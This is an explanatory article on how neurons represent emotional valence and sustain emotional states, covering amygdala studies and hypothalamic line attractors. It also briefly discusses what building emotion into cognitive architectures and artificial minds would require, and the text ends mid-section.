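# Neural coding of emotion and how emotion might be built into artificial minds

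## What are emotions, neural codes and cognitive architectures?

An emotion such as fear, anger or joy is a state, triggered by an important event, that changes what a person or animal notices, learns and does. Neuroscientists study how groups of nerve cells, or neurons, represent such states. Researchers in psychology and artificial intelligence try to build programs and robots with internal states that have similar effects. As early as 1967, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described emotion as an interrupt mechanism that stops whatever a mind is doing when something sudden and urgent happens.

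Neither group has an agreed definition of emotion. The Transmitter's *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* (2025), an article in a neuroscience magazine, describes how more than 170 researchers worked together to find out why their definitions conflict, and attributed the conflict to differing goals and assumptions. Another, simpler cause is that the word "emotion" covers several things, and people often do not say which one they mean.

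### States, feelings, moods and concepts

Suppose a large dog gets loose and runs barking at a woman on her way home. Her heart speeds up, she forgets the call she was making, and her legs are ready to run before she has decided anything. Her emotional state causes these changes. An emotional state is an internal state, triggered by something that matters to the organism or agent, that temporarily changes perception, learning and action together. Her feeling is her conscious experience of that state. A mood lasts longer, is more diffuse and has no identifiable trigger, so a jumpy week that she couldn't trace to anything would count as one. An emotion concept is knowledge of what an emotion is. A neighbour who watches calmly from a window uses the concept of fear to explain why the woman is running, but is not in a state of fear.

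Emotional states differ in valence and arousal. Valence is how good or bad something is for the organism or agent, or how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. Arousal is how activated or intense a state is, whatever its valence. Terror at a charging dog has negative valence and high arousal, while delight at a missing dog's return has positive valence and equally high arousal.

In *How should neuroscience study emotions?*, the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs argues that emotional states, feelings and concepts can occur without one another. He relies heavily on one patient, S.M., who has damage on both sides of the brain to the amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe. S.M. does not avoid threats as other people do, and she does not learn to fear a signal that comes before something unpleasant. Yet she can explain that being chased by a bear would frighten people and that frightened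 people scream and run. She has the concept of fear without the state, at least for external threats. She did panic when she inhaled carbon dioxide and felt that she was suffocating. In *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, Adolphs (2026) compares her knowledge of fear with that of a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text.

S.M.'s case does not show that the state and the feeling can occur separately, because she seems to lack the experience of fear too. There is less evidence that a state can occur without a feeling. The Transmitter describes one experiment in which researchers showed people emotional faces too briefly to be seen consciously, and the faces still changed how much of a pleasant drink people took.

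Some scientists object to using the word "fear" for anything other than a feeling. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* explains that the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux would drop the word from research on animals, and writes instead of "survival circuits" that detect and respond to challenges. One concern is that the circuit that makes a rat freeze may differ from the one that makes a person feel afraid, so a drug aimed at the first might do little for the second. Adolphs replies that scientists already study vision and memory without requiring awareness. People with blindsight, for instance, respond to things they do not consciously see. Much of this disagreement is about words, and keeping "feeling" as a separate term gives LeDoux a good part of what he asks for.

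### Recognising an emotional state without a report

Unlike the woman, who can tell a friend that she was afraid, a fruit fly cannot report its emotions, and a robot that prints "I am afraid" gives very little evidence that it has any. Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, therefore looked for signs of emotion that don't require a report. They treat an emotional state as something that events cause and that in turn causes responses, and propose four properties by which an observer can recognise it.

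Scalability means that the state varies in intensity, and that a change in intensity can change the kind of behaviour. The woman is wary of the dog when it is across the street, freezes when it is ten metres away and runs when it is closer. Prey animals also switch from freezing to fleeing as a predator approaches.

Opposite valences appear as opposite behaviours, most simply approach and withdrawal. The idea goes back to Charles Darwin, who noticed that opposite emotions tend to produce opposite postures. Anderson and Adolphs suggest a possible case in male fruit flies, which hold one wing out sideways when courting a female and raise both when threatening a rival.

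Persistence means that the state outlasts its trigger. The woman's heart is still pounding after the owner has caught the dog. Similarly, fruit flies exposed to repeated puffs of air keep moving more than usual after the puffs stop, and the chemical dopamine controls how long this lasts.

Generalisation means that many different triggers can produce the state, many different responses can follow, and the state carries over into new situations. For example, the woman jumps at a slamming door an hour later. Similarly, after researchers shook honeybees hard, the bees responded more pessimistically to an ambiguous smell unrelated to the shaking.

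These properties suit animals and machines because an observer can test them from outside and they do not refer to any particular brain structure. Adolphs defines an emotional state by what it does, not what it is made of, so an animal with a very different brain, or in principle a robot, could be in one. Three of the properties also distinguish emotional states from reflexes, since a knee-jerk is all or nothing, ends at once and has one kind of trigger. The fourth, valence, does not, because a reflex can also move an animal toward or away from something. *Examining affective structure in chickens* measures all four properties with a place preference test, in which an animal learns to seek or avoid a place that it associates with something pleasant or unpleasant.

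The list has weaknesses. *Animal emotion* classes it as a prescriptive definition, in which researchers choose some key features of human emotion and stipulate that the word means those features. A different stipulation can change which animals count as having emotions. Adolphs concedes that the line between a complicated reflex and a true emotion may turn out to be a matter of convention. The list is even easier for a machine to satisfy. In a few lines of code, a programmer could create a number that rises when a threat approaches, fades slowly and biases every later decision. This number would nominally have the four properties, but how far it functioned as an emotion would depend on what else it changed. A longer list in Adolphs helps a little, because it adds learning, priority over other behaviour and the coordination of many effects at once.

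### Three theories of emotion

Basic emotion theory holds that a small set of emotions is innate, universal and hardwired in the brain. The psychologist Paul Ekman based his case largely on the face. He found that people from different cultures read certain expressions in the same way, and he listed anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise as basic emotions. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp worked from animal experiments and wrote the names of emotional systems in capitals, such as RAGE and SEEKING, to distinguish them from the everyday words. *Molecular genetic basis of the primary emotions in young adults* attributes the differences between the two lists mostly to the researchers' methods. On this theory, the charging dog triggers a response that the woman inherited. The theory predicts that fear has its own circuit, which works in much the same way in different people and,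 for Panksepp, in other mammals.

Appraisal theory starts from the woman's evaluation of the dog. An appraisal is an evaluation, not necessarily conscious, of an event against an agent's goals, expectations and ability to cope. *Understanding Emotions* summarises the work of the psychologist Magda Arnold, who proposed three dimensions of appraisal: whether the thing is beneficial or harmful, whether it is present or absent, and how hard it is to approach or avoid. The psychologist Klaus Scherer later arranged the evaluations in a fixed order. *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography* sets out this order. A person first checks whether an event is relevant, then what it implies, then how well they can cope, and last how it fits their norms and self-image. If the same dog were behind a high fence, the woman would judge her ability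 to cope differently, and her fear might give way to mild interest. The theory predicts that brain activity corresponds more closely to these evaluations than to named emotions, and that signs of the separate checks appear one after another.

According to the theory of constructed emotion, developed by the psychologist and neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett, the brain constructs each instance of fear rather than triggering a fixed, preexisting state. Barrett and Lida, in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, describe a brain that constantly predicts what its body will need and what its senses will report. It makes these predictions by reassembling past experiences that resemble the present one. When the woman's brain groups the barking, her pounding heart and the urge to run with past instances of fear, that grouping makes the episode one of fear. People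 learn many of the groupings from their culture. Lindquist (2026), in *Emotions Are Folk Concepts in a Predicting Brain*, gives the example of anger, which is associated with blocked goals and self-assertion in the United States and with a breach of harmony and a wish to repair it in Japan. The theory predicts that neural activity varies from one instance of fear to the next, depending on the situation, and that no single pattern identifies them all.

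Adolphs proposes that basic circuits explain emotional states and Barrett's theory explains emotion concepts. In *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, the constructionists Barrett, Atzil, Bliss-Moreau and colleagues (2025) reject a similar compromise, which assigned bodily states to one theory and feelings to the other, and call the two theories irreconcilable. The dispute is over whether a brain needs concepts to produce an emotional state at all. S.M.'s case is hard to explain for anyone who thinks it does, since her concept of fear appears intact while the state is missing. But a constructionist could answer that the theory defines a concept as a set of predictions that prepares the body for action, not as what S.M. can put into words. Brain scans also provide relevant evidence, though they have not settled the dispute.

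### Neural codes

In all of these theories, the woman's fear exists in the activity of neurons, which signal to one another mostly by brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neural code is the mapping between what neurons represent, such as the danger the dog poses, and their activity. Neuroscientists distinguish several kinds of code, and a brain can use more than one at a time. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

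In a rate code, the information lies in how many spikes a neuron fires in a given time. A neuron might fire 5 spikes per second when the dog is far away, 20 when it is near and 60 when it lunges.

In a temporal code, the timing of spikes carries information that their count does not. Ten spikes spread evenly over a second and ten spikes within its first 50 milliseconds both average 10 spikes per second, but the burst could represent a dog lunging and the evenly spaced spikes a dog standing and growling.

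In a population code, the information lies in the pattern across many neurons and not in any one of them. Take two neurons, A and B, and four dogs:

| Dog | Neuron A (spikes per second) | Neuron B (spikes per second) | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, growling | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| Large, growling | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| Small, friendly | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| Large, friendly | 40 | 30 | −10 |

Subtracting neuron A's firing rate from neuron B's perfectly separates the growling dogs from the friendly ones, though no cut-off on either rate alone does. This subtraction is a simple linear decoder, a formula that multiplies each neuron's rate by a weight (here −1 for A and +1 for B) and adds up the results. Researchers fit such weights to recordings from hundreds of neurons, and a downstream neuron could compute a similar weighted sum through the strengths of its connections.

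Many neurons respond to combinations of things, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. This lets a simple decoder make distinctions that it otherwise could not. Suppose the dog and the woman can each be inside or outside a fenced yard, and she is in danger only when both are on the same side. Let x be 1 if the dog is inside and 0 if it is outside, and let y be the same for the woman. If one neuron signals only x and another only y, no weighted sum with a cut-off can pick out danger. Whatever the weights, the sums for the two dangerous cases have the same total as the sums for the two safe cases, so the dangerous sums cannot both be above a cut-off that both safe sums are below. Now add a mixed neuron, z, which fires only when both are inside. The sum 1 − x − y + 2z equals 1 in both dangerous cases and 0 in both safe ones.

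Single neurons are hard to label when they respond to combinations of signals. A cell that responds to dogs, but only in certain places and when the animal is hungry, is neither a "dog neuron" nor a "fear neuron". Adolphs thinks the amygdala probably combines signals in this way, because it receives input from several senses along with information about context and goals.

### Why decoding is not enough

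A successful decoder shows that the information is present in the neurons, but the brain may not use it. A decoder could probably distinguish a charging dog from a sleeping one using recordings from the retina, yet Adolphs points out that a person can be afraid in a dream, so the retina is not part of the fear. It is easier to mistake activity for part of the fear closer to the centre of the brain, where neurons whose activity tracks fear might be tracking the running or the racing heart that comes with it.

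To find out, researchers have to change the activity and watch what happens. If silencing or destroying a group of neurons abolishes the response, the response depends on those neurons. If switching them on produces the response when no dog is present, their activity is enough to cause it, as long as the rest of the circuit is intact. The most precise tool is optogenetics, in which researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light and control them with flashes.

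Under Anderson and Adolphs's stricter test for an emotional state, changing the state should alter many of its effects together. They borrow the idea from research on the daily clock of fruit flies. When geneticists altered parts of the clock itself, many daily rhythms shifted in parallel, but when they altered one of its outputs, only that output changed. Similarly, an experimenter who has found the neurons for fear should be able to raise or lower freezing, heart rate and stress hormones together. A small cluster of neurons in the fly comes close to meeting this test for aggression, since activating or inhibiting it changed several distinct aggressive behaviours in the same direction. Such experiments are rarely possible in people, which is why evidence from a patient like S.M. is so important.

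### Cognitive architectures and machine emotion

A neural code describes how a brain represents something, whereas a cognitive architecture is a fixed design for a whole mind, specifying its memories, its processes and how they interact. Researchers write architectures as working programs, partly to test theories of human thought and partly to control artificial agents. Two of the best known are Soar, which Allen Newell and John Laird developed, and ACT-R, from the psychologist John R. Anderson (not the neuroscientist David Anderson of the four properties). In both, temporary stores hold the current situation and if–then rules hold the agent's skills. One rule might be that if a loose dog is approaching, the agent should consider backing away. When Soar's rules do not settle what to do next, the program sets a subgoal of working it out. ACT-R gives each remembered fact a level of activation,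 so that facts it has used recently or often are easier to retrieve.

Adding fear to such a design requires choices that a verbal theory can leave vague. The designer has to decide what triggers the fear, how fast it fades, and whether it changes which memories the agent retrieves, which rules it applies, how much it learns from the episode, or all of these.

"Emotional AI" can mean three things, and only the third raises these questions. A program may recognise emotion in its users, for example by classifying the woman's face or voice as frightened. A robot may display emotion by widening its eyes and raising its pitch when a dog appears, because a designer scripted it to. Or a machine may have an internal state that functions as an emotion does. The charging dog would trigger this state, which would last after the dog had gone and change what the machine attends to, learns and does next.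 Anderson and Adolphs compare robots that reproduce emotional behaviour to human actors, and hold that a robot without a central emotional state has no emotion, however convincing its performance. A machine could also have such a state without showing it. Building emotion into an artificial mind means building this internal state, which neither recognition nor display requires.

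## How do neurons represent good and bad?

Researchers looking for valence in the brain have concentrated on the amygdala, which is damaged in S.M. Their main difficulty is that good and bad things differ in more than valence. Sugar water and an electric shock stimulate different senses and call for different movements, so a neuron that fires for the sugar water but not for the shock may be responding to sweetness or to licking.

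### Swapping the outcomes

One solution is to keep a stimulus the same and change what it predicts. Paton, Belova and colleagues (2006), in *The primate amygdala represents the positive and negative value of visual stimuli*, showed abstract images to two monkeys. After one image and a short gap, the monkey got a sip of liquid. After another it got a puff of air in the face, and after a third nothing happened. The monkeys learned to lick at a spout during the gap when they expected liquid, and to shut their eyes when they expected air. The researchers then swapped the two outcomes without warning, and the monkeys had to learn the new values.

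A neuron that responds only to an image's appearance should fire the same way before and after the swap. But 100 of 196 amygdala neurons (51%) changed their firing with the image's value. Of these, 61 fired more when an image predicted liquid and 39 fired more when it predicted air, and the two kinds were mixed together. Many neurons' firing also depended on which image was shown, but mainly while the image was on the screen. During the gap that followed, their firing mostly reflected value. Appearance and value may be harder to separate when an animal has not recently learned the value. In *An image-computable characterization of the non-conditioned linkage of visual drive and valence*, Peter, Kim and DiCarlo (2026) could partly predict from visual features alone which images would drive "positive" sites in the primate amygdala and which would drive "negative" ones.

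In the swapping experiment, the neurons' firing shifted, on average, within about a trial and a half of the shift in licking and blinking. When a monkey learned sooner, the neurons tended to change sooner. Some neurons changed before the behaviour did. Paton and colleagues infer that the monkeys could not have been relying on those neurons alone, or they would have learned faster, and that behaviour probably depends on the whole population. Paton and colleagues did not silence the neurons, so the experiment does not prove that the monkeys used them.

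Swapping outcomes also changes more than valence. *Similar Neural Activity during Fear and Disgust in the Rat Basolateral Amygdala* (2011) points out that the firing could reflect the sensory qualities of the expected outcome, the arousal it causes, or one particular emotion such as disgust. The study compared a signal that rats had learned to fear with an unpleasant fluid that disgusted them, and found similar activity in both cases, as a valence code predicts. Paton and colleagues had a partial answer to the sensory objection. Air puffs excited 34 of the 61 neurons that fired more for "good" images, so those 34 were clearly not just detecting liquid. But this also makes their firing ambiguous, because a burst could mean that the monkey expects a drink or that air has just hit its face.

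### Sums and differences

When neurons with opposite preferences lie mixed together, the way a researcher combines their activity matters a great deal. Take two invented neurons:

| Event | Neuron A (spikes per second) | Neuron B (spikes per second) | A plus B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 20 | 5 | 25 | +15 |
| Punishment | 5 | 20 | 25 | −15 |
| Nothing important | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

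The two neurons' responses total 25 for both reward and punishment, so anyone who measured only their average, 12.5, would conclude that these neurons do not distinguish good from bad. The difference between their responses shows valence, which is whether a stimulus is good or bad. The total is still useful because it shows how much the stimulus matters in either case, which neuroscientists call salience.

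The average is the same for reward and punishment only if the two kinds of neuron balance each other. With 40 neurons like A and 60 like B, the average is 11 for reward and 14 for punishment. This weak difference makes the tissue as a whole seem to respond more to bad things, even though 40% of its neurons respond more to good things.

This is a serious problem for research on people, most of which uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner detects changes in blood oxygen in cubes of tissue called voxels, which are a few millimetres across and each contain a very large number of neurons. *Neural representation of emotional valence in human amygdala and surrounding regions* (Bo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the pattern of activity across voxels predicts valence better than the average activity does. The researchers scanned 20 people looking at 20 pleasant, 20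 neutral and 20 unpleasant pictures, and showed each picture five times. The pleasant and unpleasant pictures had similar arousal ratings. One model predicted each picture's standard valence rating from the pattern across voxels, and another predicted it from the average of all voxels. The researchers trained both models on 19 people and tested them on the twentieth, repeating this until they had tested the models on everyone.

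In the core of the amygdala, the pattern predicted the ratings no better than the average did (R = 0.164 against 0.157, p = 0.42). Both beat chance but left about 97% of the variation in the ratings unexplained. Of the core voxels, 98.8% responded more to unpleasant pictures. The pattern did significantly better than the average only when the researchers widened the region to one voxel beyond the amygdala's outermost boundary. The voxels that responded more to pleasant pictures were scattered through many neighbouring structures, including the hippocampus and brainstem. So the study provides evidence for a pattern code around the human amygdala, but not within its core.

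Bo and colleagues suggest that each "negative" voxel may contain both positive and negative neurons, with negative ones in the majority, as in the 40–60 example. That would reconcile their result with the animal recordings, though imperfectly, because Paton and colleagues found more positive neurons than negative ones. Only recordings from single neurons in people could show the mixture in the human amygdala.

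### Value without value neurons

The value of a possible reward depends on both its size and its probability. Grabenhorst and Báez-Mendoza (2025), in *Dynamic coding and sequential integration of multiple reward attributes*, showed two monkeys a cue for a reward's probability and then a cue for its size, in 15 combinations. If a reward of size *m* arrives with probability *p*, its expected value is *pm*, so a 50% chance of 0.8 millilitres is worth 0.4 millilitres on average. Its risk, measured as variance, is *p*(1 − *p*)*m*². For a given size, risk is highest at 50% and equal at 25% and 75%, but expected value is three times as high at 75% as at 25%. This difference lets researchers distinguish neurons that track risk from neurons that track value.

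Of 483 amygdala neurons, 148 (30%) signalled probability, 121 (25%) signalled size and 99 (20%) signalled risk. Only 30 (6%) signalled expected value, which is about what chance would produce, because a test with a 5% false-positive rate would pick out about 24 of 483 neurons even if none coded it.

The neurons as a group nevertheless carried information about expected value. When the researchers multiplied the responses of the probability neurons by those of the size neurons, the product rose with expected value and with how often the monkeys chose such rewards in a separate task. A decoder that used all the neurons could also tell high expected value from low, though less accurately than it could tell large rewards from small ones. It relied largely on neurons that coded size. The recordings do not show that any part of the monkey's brain performs the multiplication. The experiment also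 had no punishments, so it concerns how good something is, not whether it is good or bad.

### Valence or salience?

A neuron that responds to food might be coding the food's valence or its salience, and an experiment that uses only rewards cannot show which. Some amygdala activity seems to reflect salience. In *Amygdala neural activity reflects spatial attention towards stimuli promising reward* (2014), cues that promised a reward and cues that threatened a punishment changed the firing of monkeys' amygdala neurons in the same direction.

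Kong, Ancell and colleagues (2025), in *Valence and salience encoding in the central amygdala*, measured how common valence and salience responses are in the central amygdala, which contributes to both fear and feeding. They taught ten mice that one tone came before a food pellet and another before a foot shock. Using a miniature microscope and a protein that glows when neurons are active, they followed 303 neurons through both kinds of training. They classed a neuron as coding salience if food and shock both excited it or both inhibited it, and as coding valence if it responded to the two in opposite directions or to only one. By these definitions, 65% of the neurons coded valence and 15% salience, while 20% responded to neither outcome. Far fewer neurons responded to the tones, with 19% coding valence and 2% salience.

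The 65% figure depends heavily on how valence coding is defined. Only 13.5% of the neurons responded in opposite directions to food and shock, while the other 51% responded to just one of them. A neuron that responds only to food could be coding sweetness or chewing. *Negative results positive for understanding the neural representation of valence* (Mohanta and Tye, 2025) sets a stricter standard. A neuron must distinguish positive from negative stimuli, and that distinction must be separable from features such as which sense is involved. A neuron that codes valence should respond similarly to sugar water and the odour of a potential mate, but differently to the odour of a predator. Kong and colleagues used only one good outcome and one bad one, so their experiment could not show whether any of the neurons met this standard.

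Better designs separate valence from other properties that usually accompany it. *Transformation of valence signaling in a mouse striatopallidal circuit* (2024) used six odours from two chemical families, ketones and terpenes. In each family, one odour came before sugar water, one before an air puff and one before nothing. If a population of neurons codes valence, its response to the sugar-paired ketone should resemble its response to the sugar-paired terpene more than its response to the air-puff ketone. If it codes salience, its responses to the sugar and air-puff odours should resemble each other and differ from its responses to the odours that predict nothing. This design separates valence from an odour's chemistry but not from the specific reward, because both "good" odours predict the same sugar water.

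### Opposed clusters, separate routes and odour patterns

Even within the amygdala, neurons that respond to good and bad things are arranged in different ways. The simplest arrangement is two opposed groups. Hagihara and Lüthi (2024), in *Bidirectional valence coding in amygdala intercalated clusters*, recorded from two small clusters of inhibitory neurons in mice. Foot shocks excited 78.7% of the neurons in the dorsomedial cluster, and stronger shocks produced larger responses, while sugar water and milk excited almost none. In the ventromedial cluster, 42.3% of neurons responded to the drinks when the mice were hungry, and most did not respond to shocks. After the mice had eaten freely for a day, the same drinks produced much smaller responses, which suggests that these neurons responded to the drinks' value and not simply to their taste.

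Activity in each cluster tends to suppress activity in the other. The same laboratory had earlier found that ventromedial neurons also become more active when an expected shock doesn't arrive. This fits the opponent-process theory of the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit, in which the absence of an expected bad thing produces a good state, and vice versa. The clusters are a large-scale version of neurons A and B, and a voxel that covered both would mix their signals.

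In the basolateral amygdala, which receives much of the amygdala's sensory input, neurons with opposite preferences lie close together but tend to send their signals to different places. *Divergent routing of positive and negative information from the amygdala* (Beyeler, Namburi and colleagues, 2016) compared responses to a cue for sugar with responses to a cue for bitter quinine. The sugar cue excited a larger share of the neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in seeking rewards, than of basolateral neurons overall. The quinine cue likewise excited a larger share of the neurons that project to the central amygdala. Each route still contained neurons with several kinds of response.

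Where basolateral amygdala neurons project also affects learning. In *A Circuit Mechanism for Differentiating Positive and Negative Associations* (2015), Namburi, Beyeler and colleagues used light to silence the neurons that project to the central amygdala. Mice became worse at learning fear and better at learning about rewards. Researchers have since sorted basolateral neurons by their genes and exact location as well. According to *Basolateral amygdala neurons await oscillatory recruitment into valence-relevant ensembles* (2026), it is still unclear what recruits a given neuron into a positive or negative group.

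The cortical amygdala, which receives signals about smells, does not seem to sort its activity by valence. Mice need this region to innately approach some odours and avoid others. *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits* (Howe, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from 345 neurons in this region in 13 mice presented with two attractive, two neutral and two aversive odours. About a third of the neurons responded to just one odour, and a tenth to two. A decoder could identify the odour from the population's activity. If that activity also coded valence, the decoder should have mistaken one attractive odour for the other more often than for an aversive one, but it did not. The code is high-dimensional, meaning that each odour has its own pattern of activity and the patterns do not line up along a single scale from bad to good.

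The mice were on a treadmill with their heads fixed and did not behave differently towards attractive and aversive odours. A valence signal might appear only when a mouse can approach or flee.

### Identity without valence in the hippocampus

Decoding results are easy to misread when a neural code is high-dimensional. If four neurons each fire for only one stimulus (sugar water, the odour of a female, a shock or the odour of a coyote), weights of +1, +1, −1 and −1 separate the good stimuli from the bad perfectly. But other weights would separate the two odours from the other two stimuli, or any other grouping, just as well, so successfully decoding good versus bad isn't evidence that the neurons represent valence in particular.

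In *Representations of stimulus meaning in the hippocampus*, Biane, Ladow and colleagues (2024) used a stricter test on these four stimuli. They recorded from thirsty male mice in ventral CA1, a part of the hippocampus that influences anxiety and reward seeking. They trained a decoder to distinguish one good stimulus from one bad one, such as sugar water from shock, and then tested it on the other pair. With the four imaginary neurons, this decoder would learn a weight of +1 for the sugar neuron and −1 for the shock neuron. It would learn nothing about the other two neurons, so it would perform at chance on the second pair. With neurons A and B from the table, the difference it learned from one pair would work equally well on the other.

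On the real recordings, the decoder performed at chance, although another decoder identified each stimulus accurately. The test could find shared features, because a decoder trained to tell an odour from a non-odour worked on a new pair. The only hint of valence came from an experiment with four tastes, where accuracy was 54.3% on the valence test, slightly above chance, compared with 80.2% for identity. The researchers note that this result might be due to differences in how mice move their mouths and bodies when they drink pleasant and unpleasant liquids.

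They also reversed the value of vanilla milk, which mice like, by letting mice drink it and then making them ill with an injection. The mice avoided the milk afterward. The neurons' response to the milk stayed largely the same, and became easier to tell apart from the response to unpleasantly salty water. Many of the amygdala neurons that Paton and colleagues recorded changed their firing when an image's value changed, whereas the ventral CA1 neurons continued to represent the drink's identity.

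Some researchers interpret the hippocampus differently. *Hippocampal cells segregate positive and negative engrams* (2022) describes ventral hippocampal cells that were active during a pleasant experience and others that were active during shocks, and traces their connections to partly different regions. But the two experiences differed in identity as well as valence, so the separate cells could represent two different memories rather than good and bad. Further support for Biane and colleagues comes from *Stress induces distinct social behavior states encoded by the ventral hippocampus* (2025). The researchers predicted that a single group of neurons would represent the bad state that follows foot shocks, but found that shock-induced aggression and shock-induced social hesitancy activated largely separate groups.

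### Causing approach without coding good

Howe and colleagues showed that the cortical amygdala can control approach and avoidance even though it lacks a valence code. When they used light to activate neurons at the front of this region in one part of an arena, mice avoided that part, but they sought it out when the light activated neurons at the back. The front sends more of its output to the medial amygdala, and the back sends more to the nucleus accumbens.

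The four imaginary neurons show how this is possible. Suppose that the neurons for sugar water and female odour connect to a region that drives approach, and the neurons for shock and coyote odour connect to one that drives avoidance. Activating the sugar water neuron would then cause approach, even though the firing patterns for sugar water and female odour are no more alike than those for sugar water and shock. The weights of +1 and −1 are in the connections, so a researcher who recorded only these four neurons could tell which stimulus was present but not whether it was good or bad. Similarly, in the basolateral amygdala, Beyeler and colleagues found that neurons projecting to the ventral hippocampus respond about equally to good and bad cues, but stimulating this route can make animals fearful.

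Artificial stimulation can also produce activity that no natural stimulus would. Howe and colleagues labelled neurons that were active while mice smelled an aversive odour, and later switched on only the labelled neurons at the back of the cortical amygdala. The mice approached, although the odour repels them. An aversive odour evidently activates some neurons that can cause approach, and in the recordings aversive odours did not tend to activate the front more than the back. These findings don't fully explain how the mouse ends up avoiding the odour. That may depend on exactly which neurons at each end respond, or on how later regions weight their signals.

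Mohanta and Tye conclude that researchers have put too much effort into finding "valence neurons". In their account, some brain regions, including the basolateral amygdala, reduce many stimuli to a common scale of good and bad, while others link each stimulus more directly to a response. A common scale lets an animal attacked by one predator be wary of another. Direct links are faster, and they let an animal change its response to one stimulus at a time. For example, a mouse made ill by vanilla milk can stop drinking it without losing its taste for sugar. They think most of the brain tissue involved in valence probably works through the more direct links. That is still a conjecture, because establishing how rare a general code for valence is would require tests with several good and several bad stimuli in many more regions.

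## How does the brain sustain an emotional state?

A valence code represents whether something is good or bad when it arrives, but an emotional state also has to last. The woman's heart keeps pounding after the barking has stopped. A single neuron's electrical response to a brief input usually fades within a fraction of a second, so some slower process must prolong the event's effect.

### A signal that leaks away

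The simplest description of a lasting effect is the leaky integrator, a quantity that adds up its inputs and steadily loses a fixed proportion of what it holds. If its value at the start is x(0) and no more input arrives, its value after t seconds is

x(t) = x(0)e^(−t/τ)

Here e is about 2.718, and τ (tau) is the time constant, the time a signal takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. With τ = 100 seconds, e^(−0.2), or about 82%, of the starting value remains after 20 seconds. With τ = 1 second, e^(−20), or about two billionths, remains after the same time.

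The time constant also determines whether separate events add up. Suppose something alarming happens every 20 seconds and adds 1 to the signal. With τ = 100 seconds, the signal is 1 after the first event and decays to 0.82 before the second, which raises it to 1.82. The third raises it to 2.49. If the events keep coming, the peaks level off at about 5.5, where the signal loses as much between events as each event adds. With τ = 1 second, the signal decays almost to zero between events, so it peaks at about 1 each time. A slow leak therefore provides persistence and scalability, two of the properties that Anderson and Adolphs look for in an emotional state.

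### Line attractors

A network can hold such a signal in the joint activity of many neurons. For example, suppose two hypothetical neurons, A and B, excite each other. Every second, each neuron's new activity is 0.5 times its own old activity plus 0.49 times the other's. If a stimulus drives A to 10 and leaves B at 0, a second later A is at 5 and B is at 4.9. After another second, both are at about 4.9. The difference between them has shrunk from 10 to 0.1 to 0.001, while their total has fallen only from 10 to 9.9 to 9.8.

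On a graph with A's activity on one axis and B's on the other, the pair jumps to the line where A equals B and then moves slowly along it towards zero. Its position on the line stores how strong the stimulus was. Neuroscientists often picture this as a ball rolling quickly down the side of a gully and then drifting slowly along the floor. If both weights were exactly 0.5, the total activity would never fall and the pair could rest anywhere on the line, which would make it an exact line attractor. Activity in real networks leaks away, so researchers call their line attractors approximate.

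Researchers who record from real neurons have to estimate the weights, so they find the set that best predicts the activity at each step from the activity just before it. They then calculate how much activity survives a step in each direction. In the example, 99% of the total and 1% of the difference survive each step. If a fraction λ survives each step, the time constant is 1/|ln λ| steps. With one-second steps, that gives 99.5 seconds for the total and 0.2 seconds for the difference. When one time constant is much longer than all the others, the network has an approximate line attractor.

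### Aggression in the mouse hypothalamus

The hypothalamus, an evolutionarily old region at the base of the brain, helps control instinctive behaviours such as feeding, mating and fighting. Switching on one group of its neurons with light makes a male mouse attack, and silencing them stops natural fighting. It was therefore puzzling that very few of these neurons fire specifically during attacks. Most have mixed selectivity and are active in several phases of an encounter.

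Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, looked for the answer in the combined activity of many neurons. They reanalysed recordings from six male mice, each of which had met unfamiliar mice in its home cage. Their switching linear model compresses the activity of all the recorded neurons into seven or eight dimensions, each a weighted sum of the neurons' activity. It also divides the recording into stretches that each follow one of three or four sets of linear dynamics. The model needs several sets because a single one can describe only simple patterns of decay, growth or rotation, and a brain's dynamics may change when a fight begins. The researchers fitted the model without using any record of when the mice sniffed or attacked.

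In the stretches that contained most of the attacks, one dimension had an estimated time constant of over 100 seconds, far longer than the rest. It accounted for 19.5% of the variance in neural activity, and about 20% of the neurons contributed to it. When the researchers compared this dimension with the videos, its average value on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.30 during sniffing, 0.66 during dominance mounting (a mild form of aggression), and 0.82 during attack. A cut-off on this value distinguished sniffing from attack or mounting well, while none of the other dimensions did better than chance.

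A typical attack lasted about five seconds, but the slow signal stayed high between attacks and took tens of seconds to decay after the intruder was removed. When a second male arrived, the activity moved abruptly off the line and soon returned to nearly the same point on it. Mice with longer time constants spent more time attacking (r² = 0.77 across 14 mice).

Nair and colleagues suggest that position on the line represents the intensity of an aggressive state. They also suggest that the signal could instead accumulate evidence until it reaches a threshold for mounting or attacking, and that both explanations could be true. The time constants are rough because encounters between males lasted only about five minutes on average, which left little time to observe such a slow decay. *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2024) reanalyses data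 from the same study with a model that estimates its own uncertainty, and again finds a line of slow points. The line is therefore less likely to be an artefact of one fitting method, though the reanalysis adds no new animals.

The medial preoptic area, another part of the hypothalamus, has a different code. Stimulating neurons there makes male mice mount. During mating, different preoptic neurons fired one after another as the male moved from sniffing to mounting to copulation. The model showed no slow dimension in this area during mating or fighting. In the aggression region, it showed a line attractor during both behaviors, built from mostly different neurons in each. The slow code therefore seems to be specific to the region rather than to aggression. In this region, which neurons are active could indicate the kind of state, while position along the line indicates its intensity.

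This contrast between regions may not hold for every behaviour. *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* reports that preoptic activity in female mice stayed changed long after they began attacking pups, and that it tracked the prolonged aggressive state better than it tracked individual attacks.

### Pushing activity along the line

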